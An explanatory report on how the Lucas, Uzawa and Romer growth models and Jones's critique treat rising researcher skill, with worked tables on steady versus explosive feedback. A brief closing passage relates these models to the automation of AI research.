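# Human capital in growth theory as a precedent for rising researcher quality

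## What human capital is, and what makes growth steady or explosive

Human capital is the skill that people acquire through schooling, training and practice. Economists call it capital because it takes time to build and raises output later. Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker developed the concept in the early 1960s, and within a few years economists were using it in growth theory, the study of why income per person rises over decades.

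In some growth models, rising skill drives growth directly. In others, skill matters because skilled people do research, which adds to the knowledge that everyone in the economy uses. The research models could produce a feedback loop in which better-educated researchers find more ideas, some of those ideas help educate and equip the next generation, and that generation finds still more. Whether the loop speeds up, runs at a constant pace or dies away depends on how strong the feedback is, which can't be described precisely without a measure of skill.

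### Skill measured in workers

Robert Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, defined a person's human capital, h, as their general skill level, measured so that one worker with skill h produces as much as two workers with skill h/2, or one half-time worker with skill 2h. If N identical workers each spend a share u of their working time on production and the rest on study, the labour that enters production is N × u × h, which Lucas calls the effective workforce. For example, 1,000 workers with skill 1 who spend 80% of their time producing form an effective workforce of 800. Raising everyone's skill to 1.25 would increase it to 1,000, and so would hiring 250 more people like them.

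Quality and number are interchangeable because only their product appears in the equation for output. The same holds for research if researcher quality means output per researcher at a given stock of ideas. Effective research is then the number of researchers multiplied by their quality, so doubling quality has the same effect as doubling the headcount. The definition also makes skill observable, at least in principle, through wages. In Lucas's model, where firms compete for workers, the hourly wage is proportional to human capital, h, so a worker who earns 50% more than another has 50% more human capital.

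This approach assumes that enough weak workers can always replace a strong one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) notes in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that it makes different types of labour "perfect substitutes when measured in efficiency units". The assumption is roughly true for digging a trench but doubtful for proving a theorem, since any number of people who cannot follow the proof will not replace one person who can. It can also undervalue having more people, because ten people can tend ten experiments at once and one person with ten times the ability perhaps cannot. It is a simplification, safest for modest changes in average skill.

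### Skill and ideas as economic goods

Skill and ideas are both knowledge in the everyday sense, but they behave quite differently as goods. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, drew the line by asking whether one person's use of a good gets in the way of another's. Economists call a good "rival" if it does. Romer compares the ability to add with the design for a new product. The ability to add is rival: it belongs to a human body, which can be in only one place and can work on only a few problems at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. A design is nonrival. Once an engineer has drawn it up, any number of factories can work from it, and a copy costs next to nothing compared with the original. (Its owner may still be able to keep others from using it, by patent or by secrecy; that is a separate property, which Romer calls excludability.)

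Skill also differs from ideas in that it is lost when a person dies, whereas a scientific law or blueprint the person produced remains. Because each person has a finite number of years in which to acquire skill, this is a problem for any theory in which skill rises forever. Lucas recognized that if young people inherited none of their elders' human capital, a family's stock would stay constant however hard each member studied. For skill to rise from one generation to the next, newcomers must start at a level proportional to the one their elders have reached. Romer objects that such models combine the skill that dies with a person and the knowledge that does not into one variable. If the two are kept separate, h is a person's skill and A is the stock of ideas. Calculus is part of A, while the ability to use it, which every student has to acquire afresh, is part of h.

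The distinction matters for growth because output can more than double when an economy doubles all its inputs. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. If it doubles only the rival inputs, by adding a second factory and 100 more workers, it makes twice as many drives from the same design. If it had also spent 20,000 hours on the design, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, then doubling all its inputs would have tripled the amount of storage it makes.

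Skill does not work this way. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) illustrates the contrast with computers, which are rival, just as an hour of a surgeon's time is. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, while one new idea can make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas ever found, and people find those ideas. If more ideas also lead to more people, or to more capable ones, the result is a feedback loop, which could accelerate because of increasing returns like those in the disk-drive example.

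### A test for steady and explosive growth

The simplest mathematical description of a quantity that feeds on itself is

dx/dt = c·x^p

where x is the quantity, dx/dt the amount added to it per year, c a constant, and p the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^(p−1), and the three possible cases follow from that expression. If p is less than 1, the growth rate falls as x gets bigger. If p equals 1, x drops out, the growth rate is c forever, and growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with x, which makes x rise faster, which raises the growth rate again.

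The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. It gives the size of each and, in brackets, its annual growth rate at that moment. The figures are this report's own calculations from the equation.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.3%) | 2.7 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.1%) | 6.0 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
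| 99 | 4.0 (1.0%) | 7.2 (2%) | 10,000 (200%) |
| 100 | 4 (1%) | 7.4 (2%) | infinite |

When p is above 1, the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date because its doubling times shrink by a constant factor. This is called finite-time blow-up. With p = 1, every doubling takes about 35 years. With p = 0.5, the first takes 41 years, the second 59, and each later one about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, the first takes 29 years, the second 21, the third 15, and each later one about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 100 years. In general, blow-up happens after 1/((p−1)·g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. With p = 1.5 and g = 0.02, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula in other symbols.

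Some growth models blow up, meaning that they reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) interprets this as physicists interpret singularities in their own equations, as a sign that some force the model leaves out must take over before that date. Such a model can still describe a long stretch of history well. Exponential growth has a milder form of the same defect, since many exponentials turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Ord also shows that growth can be explosive, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without a blow-up. If dx/dt equals x·log(x), the growth rate rises without limit but x is finite at every date. If dx/dt is instead a power of x, explosive growth and a blow-up always occur together.

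World population is the standard historical case of p above 1. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a blow-up curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve, which corresponds to p = 2, reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Michael Kremer's 1993 work, which Ord summarises, found much the same pattern over a far longer span, with the growth rate of population roughly proportional to its size. Fertility then fell, and population growth has been slowing around the world. The curve failed as a forecast because its equation did not account for the fall in fertility.

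Exponential growth is the boundary between growth that fades and growth that explodes. Economists call it a knife-edge case because it requires p to be exactly 1. But when p is close to 1, the difference can take a long time to show. A quantity that starts out growing 2% a year with p = 1.01 reaches infinity only after 5,000 years (own arithmetic), and for centuries nobody could tell it from an exponential.

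Growth models usually have several quantities in them, such as capital, skill and ideas. In these models, the counterpart of p = 1 is what economists call balanced growth, a path on which each quantity grows at its own constant percentage rate. Many growth models have such a path because their builders wanted to match the American growth record.

### Two per cent a year

Income per person in the United States rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Jones shows in the 2015 survey that a straight line of 2% growth a year on a logarithmic chart fits this rise closely. Income fell by almost a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy had already passed its earlier peak.

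The line is not perfectly straight, and how much growth seems to have accelerated depends on which periods are compared. Growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Splitting the same data at 1950 shows a smaller rise, from 2.06% for 1900 to 1950 to 2.16% for 1950 to 2007, with faster growth before 1973 than after in the later period.

The power law shows roughly how much feedback this steadiness rules out. Suppose, crudely, that income had followed the equation above, with growth starting at 1.76% a year in 1870. With p = 1.5, income would have become infinite by 1984. With p = 1.2, growth would have reached 3.4% a year by 2007, well above the actual rate. With p = 1.1, it would have reached only 2.3%, which is hard to distinguish from the actual record (own arithmetic throughout). The American record therefore indicates that p, the strength of the feedback,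 is close to 1, though it could be slightly higher or lower.

Steady growth was also new. According to figures that Jones assembles, income per person in Western Europe and the United States combined grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, by 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and by 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. Growth accelerated over the centuries, but in the United States, the frontier economy, it then roughly stopped accelerating while schooling spread. Over the twentieth century, the average education of the labour force rose by a little under a year per decade.

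Schooling was not the only thing that made researchers more productive. In an article excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones reviews the inventions of the past 150 years, from electric light to the internet, and observes that many automated part of the work of finding ideas, for instance through better scientific instruments. None of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Why did growth not accelerate, if more capable people produce better ideas and those ideas make people more capable?

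One possible answer is that the feedback loop was too weak, and more schooling gave a one-time gain spread over many decades. Lucas distinguishes such changes, called level effects, from changes that permanently alter the growth rate. His example is a reform that removes an inefficiency worth 5% of output. Phased in over ten years, it adds half a percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards, though income stays higher permanently. Another possible answer is that the loop worked but something else offset it. Jones suggests in the 2023 paper that a great new technology every few decades may be what kept growth from slowing down. On that reading, steady 2% growth is the net result of two large opposing forces, one of which was the improvement of researchers. The two answers are compatible, but they have different implications for what would happen if researchers began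 to improve much faster.

That last possibility is why these models are worth revisiting now. Li and colleagues restate the argument of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) as a loop of the same form, in which AI systems add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The outcome again depends on whether an exponent is above 1, and Li and colleagues state clearly that present evidence does not establish that it is. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make economic growth accelerate, though he expects the tasks that remain hard to automate to slow the process. The human record is the longest available record of researchers getting better, but Romer's distinction gives a reason for care in using it as a guide to AI. The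 skill of an AI researcher is software, which Romer lists among the ideas that outlive their makers and that anyone can copy.

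## Growth from skill alone: Uzawa in 1965 and Lucas in 1988

The simplest models in which rising skill drives growth have no researchers. Technology stays the same, and income per person rises only because each generation is more skilled than the last. Hirofumi Uzawa published the first such model in 1965, and Lucas rebuilt it in 1988 to study why some countries grow so much faster than others. Economists now call it the Uzawa–Lucas model. Its steady growth depends on one assumption about how people learn.

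### The two sectors

Everyone in the model divides their working time between producing goods and studying. As before, u is the share of time spent producing, so 1 − u is the share spent studying. Output, Y, depends on physical capital, K, and on the effective workforce, u × h × N:

Y = A · K^α · (u·h·N)^(1−α) · h_a^γ

Here α is capital's share of income, and A, the stock of ideas, is constant. The last term, which Lucas calls the external effect of human capital, allows the average skill of the workforce, h_a, to raise everyone's productivity, since people may get more done among skilled colleagues. The strength of this effect is γ. One person's studies hardly change the average, so nobody considers this benefit when deciding how long to study.

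The second sector produces skill:

dh/dt = B · h^ζ · (1 − u)

where B is the productivity of study time and ζ is the exponent on existing skill. Students need time and the skill they already have, and nothing else. Buildings, books and computers don't appear in the equation. "Everything hinges on exactly how this is done," Lucas writes of the link between study and skill.

Sasakura (2023) explains in *Optimal Schooling for Economic Growth* that in Uzawa's version, 1 − u was the share of workers employed as teachers rather than the time that people spend at school, and there was no external effect. Uzawa also assumed diminishing returns to study time, so that doubling 1 − u less than doubles the speed of learning. That changes how much study is worthwhile, but since the share of time spent studying cannot keep rising in any case, whether growth can last depends on the exponent ζ instead.

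### Learning with ζ below, at and above 1

Dividing the learning equation by h gives the growth rate of skill, B·h^(ζ−1)·(1−u). If the study share is constant, this is the power law of the previous section with ζ in place of p. The table gives the fastest possible skill growth at each skill level, with everyone studying full time and B equal to 5% (own arithmetic).

| Skill, h | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.5 |
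|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

Lucas used this upper limit to show that ζ below 1 cannot sustain growth. Nobody can study more than full time, so skill can never grow faster than B·h^(ζ−1), and with ζ below 1 that limit falls towards zero as h rises. Skill keeps rising, but each percentage gain takes longer than the last. With ζ = 0.5 and a constant study share, skill that starts out growing at 0.9% a year is 30 times higher after a thousand years and growing at 0.16%. With ζ = 1 it would be about 8,000 times higher and still growing at 0.9% (own arithmetic). Lucas concluded that a model with ζ below 1 would merely complicate Robert Solow's standard growth model, in which lasting growth comes from technology that improves for reasons outside the model.

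With ζ = 1, h drops out of the growth rate, so a given share of time spent studying raises skill by the same percentage however high skill already is. Lucas adopted this linearity assumption from Uzawa because it lets income per person grow forever through learning alone.

With ζ above 1, the percentage growth rate of skill rises with the level of skill, for a given study share. If the study share doesn't fall, growth is explosive and skill reaches infinity at a finite date. Lucas did not discuss this case.

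### The American calibration

To fit the model to data, Lucas assumed that the United States was on a balanced growth path from 1909 to 1957, the period for which Edward Denison had broken growth down into its sources. The table shows which values Lucas took from Denison's data and which he inferred from the model.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of hours worked | 1.3% a year | data |
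| Growth of consumption per person | 1.4% a year | data |
| Growth of skill, h | 0.9% a year | data |
| Capital's share of income, α | 0.25 | data |
| Share of income saved | 10% | data |
| External effect, γ | 0.417 | inferred |
| Productivity of study time, B | 0.05 | inferred |
| Share of time spent producing, u | 82% | inferred |

Lucas chose the size of the external effect, γ, to fit the gap between the growth of consumption and the growth of skill. On a balanced path, consumption grows (1−α+γ)/(1−α) times as fast as skill, so the two would grow at the same rate if there were no external effect. For that ratio to equal 1.4/0.9, γ must be 0.417, which means that doubling everyone's skill would make the economy a third more productive on top of the direct gain (own arithmetic). Lucas had no separate evidence that skilled colleagues make people that much more productive.

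Lucas also inferred B indirectly, from the return on capital. An economy that saves 10% of its income and grows by 2.7% a year in total has capital worth 3.7 years of income. If a quarter of income goes to the owners of that capital, they earn 6.75% a year. If people divide their time sensibly between work and study, study must earn the same return. That return has three parts: B itself, the 0.5% a year by which the wage for a given skill rises, and the 1.3% a year by which the family that shares the skill grows. That leaves 4.95%, or about 5%, for B (the breakdown is this report's own arithmetic from Lucas's equations). Skill grows at B times the share of time spent studying, so for skill to grow by 0.9% a year, people must spend 18% of their time studying and 82% producing.

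The model can reproduce the American record with these numbers, but that is weak evidence that it is right. Lucas himself says it fits the data exactly as well as Solow's model, which assumes that technology improves by about 1% a year. He also fits a version with no external effect. In that version, skill has to grow at 1.4% a year and people spend 28% of their time acquiring it, with training at work supplying the growth that schooling does not.

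The 0.9% figure is also a problem because Denison obtained it mainly from the rise in the workforce's schooling. On a balanced path the study share is constant, so each generation spends the same number of years at school, and an index based on years of schooling would not rise. Lucas was therefore using growth measured while schooling was expanding to describe an economy in which years of schooling are constant.

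### Why growth in the model doesn't accelerate

The model limits growth in two ways. One is that study time cannot exceed 100% of working time. If Americans had doubled their study share from 18% to 36%, skill would have grown at 1.8% a year instead of 0.9%, and consumption per person at 2.8%, permanently. This is a growth effect, unlike the level effects described earlier, but the effective workforce would have fallen by 22% at first and taken about 28 years to overtake its old path. A second doubling would have taken the study share to 72%, and a third would be impossible. At 100%, skill would grow at 5% a year, but nobody would produce anything (own arithmetic).

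People would stop well short of that limit. Lucas calculated what an ideal planner who took the external effect into account would choose. The answer depends on how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, since faster growth means consuming less now. In the case with the fastest growth he reports, the planner has people study 48% of the time, skill grows at 2.4% a year and consumption grows at 3.7%. In the slowest-growth case, people study 28% of the time and consumption grows at 2.2%.

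In Sasakura's version of the model, skill also decays at a constant rate, which lowers the fastest possible growth to B minus that rate. In one of his numerical examples, reducing decay from 5% to 1% a year raises growth from 4% to 6%. Estimates of the actual decay rate vary widely, and he cites one of 4.3% a year for Greek teachers. If Lucas's Americans had lost skill that fast, B would have to be about 9.3% to match the same return on capital, and people would have to study 56% of the time to achieve the same growth of 0.9% (own arithmetic). The figure of 82% of time spent on production therefore depends on skill lasting.

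Lucas inferred the 5% from saving and growth in one country over half a century, not from measurements of how fast people can learn. This maximum growth rate of skill is fixed only because ζ is 1. If ζ were above 1, the maximum would rise with skill.

Growth also doesn't accelerate because output has no effect on learning. The external effect gives goods production strongly increasing returns. If capital and skill both double, output rises by a factor of about 2.7 (own arithmetic), which could make growth accelerate. But K and Y don't appear in the learning equation, so for a given study share, skill grows at the same rate whatever happens to output. Capital can't start an acceleration by itself either, because its exponent is only 0.25 and it runs into diminishing returns unless skill rises too. Its growth rate therefore settles at about 1.56 times that of skill. The external effect makes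 income grow faster than skill, but the ratio between their growth rates stays constant.

The external effect could still change how much people choose to study. According to *The Lucas Growth Model*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, the direction of the change depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. If they are very willing, the external effect leads them to save more and skill grows faster. If they are less willing, skill grows more slowly, and at a point in between the effect makes no difference. In all three cases, growth continues at a constant rate.

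Bosi, Lloyd-Braga and Nishimura, in *Externalities of human capital*, removed this brake. In their model, which leaves out physical capital, people learn faster when those around them are more skilled. For the workforce as a whole, this is equivalent to raising ζ above 1. They prove that balanced growth is then impossible. In the equilibria they find, people work more and more until, at a finite date, they stop studying and skill reaches a ceiling. Sasakura cites two other models of this kind in which an external effect on education instead leads to several possible steady states. An exponent above 1 makes explosive growth possible if people keep studying, but it doesn't ensure that they will choose to.

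### Finite lives and inherited skill

An obvious objection to ζ = 1 is that individuals don't seem to learn that way. People acquire skill rapidly when young, more slowly in middle age and eventually hardly at all. Their earnings follow a similar pattern, rising quickly in the first decade of work and levelling off later. Each further percentage gain seems to get harder, which would mean that ζ is below 1.

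Lucas replies that as people age, they also have less time left to use what they learn. Suppose a year of full-time study raises skill by 10% at any age and costs a year's wages. Someone with 40 working years left gains four years' wages. Someone with five years left gains only half a year's wages and would do better to keep working (own arithmetic, ignoring interest). People therefore study less as they age, even though learning is no harder at 60 than at 25. Lucas relies here on Rosen's *A Theory of Life Earnings* (1976), which showed that a learning equation with ζ = 1 is consistent with the evidence on individual earnings.

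The reply makes the assumption defensible but does not establish it, because the same earnings pattern would appear if learning did get harder, or if both explanations were partly true. Even perfect evidence about individuals would not settle the question for an economy, because its growth over a century depends on what passes from one generation to the next.

According to Johns Hopkins University's notes, the economist Gregory Mankiw argued in 1995 that more schooling can prolong a period of growth but cannot sustain it forever, because a life is finite. He separated human capital from knowledge, much as Romer separates skill from ideas.

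Lucas gets round this with the inheritance within families described earlier, in which each newcomer starts at a fixed, possibly small, proportion of the elders' skill. If generations are 30 years apart, growth of 0.9% a year makes each generation 31% more skilled than the last. Newcomers who start at a fifth of their elders' level would then have to raise their skill to about 6.5 times its starting level during their lives, and their children would have to do the same from a starting point 31% higher (own arithmetic).

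But the starting level must rise in exact proportion to the elders' skill. If it rose by only 0.9% for every 1% rise in their skill, each generation's improvement would be about a tenth smaller than the last, and skill would level off at about 15 times its original level. If it rose by 1.1%, the improvements would grow with each generation (own arithmetic). The model therefore depends on linearity both in how a person learns and in how a family passes on what it has learned.

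It is hard to see why the inheritance would be proportional. Children today are not born knowing more than children in 1900 were. They have better textbooks, better-trained teachers and more discoveries to learn about, and much of that improvement is in ideas rather than skill. Romer objected that h in the Lucas model covers both. The Johns Hopkins notes point out that h behaves like neither human capital nor knowledge in Mankiw's sense. It rises without limit, which no individual's skill can do. Yet each person decides how much to study based on their private return, even though hardly anyone contributes more than a trivial part of the world's knowledge. The notes conclude that the model is probably more useful for working out what people ought to do than for describing what they do.

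Lucas made a similar assumption about learning on the job. Workers who make a particular product improve quickly at first, then slowly, then not at all. But in the third model of his 1988 paper, skill at making a product keeps growing at a constant rate as long as the same share of the workforce makes it. He justifies this by saying that the equation represents an economy where new products keep appearing and some of the skill workers gained on old products carries over to them. This too leaves open why new products should keep arriving and why the skill should carry over in just the right proportion.

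### The linearity critique

Any model with lasting exponential growth contains an equation like the one Lucas used for skill, in which a quantity's increase is proportional to its own size. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, makes this a general criticism of growth theory and argues that economists have differed mainly over which quantity to choose. Lucas chose skill, but he gave no independent reason to think that the exponent on skill is exactly 1.

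Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, was harsher. Lucas had emphasised that slightly diminishing returns would make permanent growth impossible, but he had not noticed that slightly increasing returns would be just as destructive. Solow's example is an economy that invests 10% of its output, has physical capital worth about one year's output, and produces output in proportion to capital raised to the power 1.05. Raising capital by 20% then raises output by a little over 21%, and he thinks this deviation from constant returns might be too small to detect. Yet output becomes infinite in about 200 years. He writes that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect an exponent of exactly 1.

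Solow's 200 years is for an economy that starts out growing at 10% a year, so it doesn't carry over to human skill. With the same exponent of 1.05, skill that starts out growing at 0.9% a year would take about 2,200 years to become infinite (own arithmetic). Solow anticipates the reply that a sufficiently distant explosion doesn't matter. He says that delaying it for a million years would require an exponent so close to 1 that nobody could tell the difference. For skill that starts out growing at 0.9% a year, the exponent could be no higher than about 1.0001 (own arithmetic).

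This is a strong objection to treating the model as a theory of growth over all time, but a weaker one to using it for a century or two, since an exponent slightly above or below 1 gives almost the same answer over that span. Solow also objected that the better cross-country studies, in his judgement, tended to favour an extended version of his own model, with diminishing returns to capital of all kinds.

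A small change in the exponent ζ can push this economy into explosive growth, but a shock to capital cannot. Arnold (1997), in *Stability of the Steady-State Equilibrium in the Uzawa-Lucas Model*, proves that without external effects the economy returns to balanced growth after a disturbance. Suppose a war destroys half of the factories but leaves people's skills intact. Capital is scarce, so interest rates are high and wages are low. Because saving earns a higher return than study, people rebuild the capital stock, and wages rise until the two returns are equal again. Growth then goes back to its old rate, which depends only on B and on people's patience and willingness to accept uneven consumption. The country may remain permanently poorer than one that had no war, but it grows just as fast.

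### What a century of steady growth can show

The table is a test of whether steady growth in skill would confirm that ζ is 1. It assumes that skill growth starts at 0.9% a year and that the study share stays constant (own arithmetic).

| ζ | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 200 years | Skill becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62% | 0.47% | never |
| 0.9 | 0.83% | 0.76% | never |
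| 1 | 0.90% | 0.90% | never |
| 1.1 | 0.99% | 1.10% | 1,111 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 9% | 222 years |

After a century, ζ = 1.1 has raised the growth rate of skill by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for any measure of skill to detect. Consumption grows about 1.56 times as fast as skill in Lucas's calibration, so its growth rate has risen by about 0.14 points. That is still much smaller than the half-point gap between measured output growth and measured capital growth that Lucas accepted when he fitted the model. ζ = 1.5 would be easier to rule out, because consumption growth would have risen from 1.4% to about 2.5% a year. A hundred years of steady growth therefore rules out strong feedback in learning but can't distinguish exact linearity from a slow explosion.

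The test also assumes that the study share was constant, but it rose as schooling spread in the twentieth century. If ζ were 1, doubling the share of time spent studying would have doubled the growth rate of skill, yet American income growth rose only slightly. As a rough illustration, suppose skill grew at a steady 0.9% a year for a century. If the study share doubled over that time, ζ would be about 0.23, and if it rose by only a quarter, ζ would be about 0.75 (own arithmetic). Neither figure is a real estimate, because nobody observes skill directly and part of income growth came from new ideas. But both are below 1, because if people studied more and growth did not increase, learning probably has diminishing returns. The steady growth would then have come from rising study time, which must eventually stop rising, or from something outside the Lucas model.

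### Physical capital in education

In 1991, Sergio Rebelo added physical capital to the learning equation, so that students use classrooms and equipment as well as their own time and skill. This relaxes the requirement that ζ be exactly 1. According to Johns Hopkins University's summary of his result, growth can last forever if some factor, or combination of factors, can accumulate indefinitely without diminishing returns. For example, if learning depends on capital with an exponent of 0.1 and on skill with an exponent of 0.9, the two together can sustain growth, though neither could alone. The exponents must still add up to exactly 1, so learning must be linear in skill and capital combined rather than in skill alone.

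The change also makes the model harder to analyse, because skill no longer grows independently of the goods sector. Arnold reports that economists had proved that such an economy returns to balanced growth from any starting point if education uses more capital relative to skill than goods production does. He considers that case unrealistic. For the more plausible case, they had proved it only for economies that start close to the balanced path.

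It also lets Lucas's external effect accelerate growth, which stays steady when students need only time and skill to learn. Capital grows about 1.56 times as fast as skill in his calibration. With exponents of 0.1 on capital and 0.9 on skill in the learning equation, this has roughly the same effect as raising ζ to 1.056. Skill growth would rise from 0.9% to about 0.95% a year over the first century, and skill would become infinite after some 2,000 years (own arithmetic).

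## Skill as the input to research: Romer in 1990 and Jones's objection in 1995

In the Lucas model the stock of ideas never changes, so all growth comes from rising skill. Romer's 1990 model instead holds skill constant, and skilled people find new ideas, which accumulate for as long as anyone does research. Whether growth lasts therefore depends on the equation for research rather than the equation for learning.

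### Romer's research equation

Romer divides skilled people between manufacturing and research. The researchers add to the stock of ideas at the rate

dA/dt = δ · (h·L) · A

where L is the number of researchers, h is their skill and δ is a constant that measures how productive research is. The product h·L is the human capital employed in research, or effective research. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ·h·L. For example, if δ is 0.00002, then 1,000 researchers with skill 1 make ideas grow by 2% a year, and so do 500 researchers with skill 2.

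The stock of ideas appears on the right because every researcher can learn from every earlier discovery. A patent stops competitors from making someone else's widget, but it doesn't stop them from studying the patent to design something new. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who had the same education a hundred years ago. The two have the same human capital, but the modern engineer gets more done by drawing on a century of solved design problems. With the same stock of ideas they would be equally productive, so they are equally good researchers.

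Romer set the exponent on A to exactly 1 and acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If existing ideas helped research less than proportionally, the productivity of skilled people in manufacturing would outgrow their productivity in research, some of them would leave research for manufacturing, and growth would slow down. He chose the linear form partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He said data would be needed to determine whether they were.

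Since growth depends on the total amount of human capital in research, larger economies should grow faster, which economists call a scale effect. If two identical countries had always been one integrated economy, they would have twice the human capital and more than twice the growth rate, because a larger economy also puts a larger share of its skilled people into research. The number of unskilled workers does not affect growth. A subsidy for hiring researchers also raises growth permanently, whereas in Solow's model such policies affect only the level of output.

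### A growth rate that doubles every 35 years

Romer kept the total amount of human capital constant, mainly to simplify the mathematics but also because finite lives limit how much schooling a population of constant size can have. He accepted that human capital had been rising and that more of it than ever was going into research.

Romer's equation predicts accelerating growth if effective research rises. Suppose effective research grows by 2% a year, through more researchers or better ones. The growth rate of ideas is proportional to effective research, so it also rises by 2% a year (2% of itself, not two percentage points) and doubles about every 35 years. Ideas that start out growing at 1% a year grow at 2% after 35 years, 4% after 70 and 7.4% after a century. After that century, there are about 24 times as many ideas as at the start, compared with 2.7 times as many if growth had stayed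 at 1% (own arithmetic).

This is explosive growth, but the stock of ideas stays finite at every date because its growth rate rises only exponentially. For the stock to become infinite in finite time, ideas would have to make researchers more skilled. If each 1% rise in the stock of ideas raised researchers' skill by 0.1%, the exponent on A would in effect be 1.1. A stock that started growing at 1% a year would then become infinite after 1,000 years, even with a constant number of researchers (own arithmetic).

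Once schooling reached a ceiling, growth would stop accelerating but stay at the higher rate. The twentieth-century expansion of education and research should therefore have raised the growth rate permanently.

### Jones's test

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, checked that prediction against the historical record. He reasoned that if growth depends on some quantity, and that quantity has risen a great deal and stayed high, then growth should have risen too, unless something else cancelled the effect.

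Jones first checked that American growth had been steady. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, overestimates income in 1987 by only about 5%.

He then compared research with productivity in the four countries for which he had data. The data started in 1950 for the United States and in 1965 for France, Germany and Japan, and ran to the late 1980s. He measured productivity by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't account for.

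| Country | Scientists and engineers in research | Trend in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | under 200,000 in 1950, almost 1 million by the late 1980s | none |
| Japan | about 120,000 in 1965, over 400,000 in 1987 | down |
| France | strong rise since 1965 | down |
| Germany | strong rise since 1965 | none |

Romer's equation predicts that a fivefold increase in researchers of the same quality should have made American growth five times as fast. Growth of about 2% a year in 1950 would have risen to 10% by the late 1980s (own arithmetic).

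Growth rates vary widely from year to year, so Jones could not measure their trend precisely. He estimated that average American growth changed by a tenth of a percentage point between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9. Even a rise of 1.9 points would only have doubled the growth rate.

The French and Japanese declines are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries were rebuilding after the war and Jones expects growth to slow as a country recovers. Ideas also cross borders, so a country's growth need not depend on its own researchers. Jones replies that treating the four countries as a single economy would give the same result, since research rose steeply in all of them.

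Jones counted people, whereas the variable in Romer's equation is human capital. For a fall in quality to have cancelled the rise in numbers in the United States, the average researcher's quality would have had to fall by about four-fifths (own arithmetic). Rapid expansion may have brought some less able people into research, but hardly enough to cause so large a fall, and the average American adult's education rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986. If researchers' quality rose instead, the gap between the model's prediction and the record is even wider.

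### The idea production function

Jones kept most of Romer's model and changed the exponent on ideas. He worked out the new version in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In the form he uses in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), with quality written out, the equation is

dA/dt = c · (h·L)^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 0.5, then doubling the number of researchers raises the number of new ideas by only 41%, perhaps because some of them make the same discovery at the same time. The exponent β measures how strongly a larger stock of ideas lowers the growth rate that given research produces. Romer's equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

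If effective research is constant, this is the power law from the opening section with p = 1 − β. A negative β gives a blow-up, a β of zero gives exponential growth, and a positive β gives growth that fades. Models with a positive β are called semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research people choose to do, but it lasts only if effective research keeps rising.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c·(h·L)^λ / A^β. For this to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effective research, which is the growth of numbers plus the growth of quality. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of ideas. It follows that

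growth of ideas = λ × (growth of numbers + growth of quality) / β

Jones states the formula in terms of the number of researchers alone. Adding their quality requires no new assumption, because h and L appear in the equation only as a product.

For example, take λ = 1 and β = 3, let the number of researchers grow by 1% a year, and let their quality grow by 0.9%, the rate Lucas used for skill. Ideas then grow by 1.9/3, or 0.63% a year. Without the growth in quality, ideas would grow by 0.33% a year (own arithmetic).

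The next table shows how much the growth of ideas depends on β. In each column, λ is 1, ideas initially grow at 1% a year, and effective research grows by 2% a year forever (own arithmetic).

| Year | β = 0 (Romer) | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 35 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.80% |
| 70 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.73% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.70% |
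| 200 | 55% | 8.6% | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| Long run | no limit | 10% | 2% | 0.67% |

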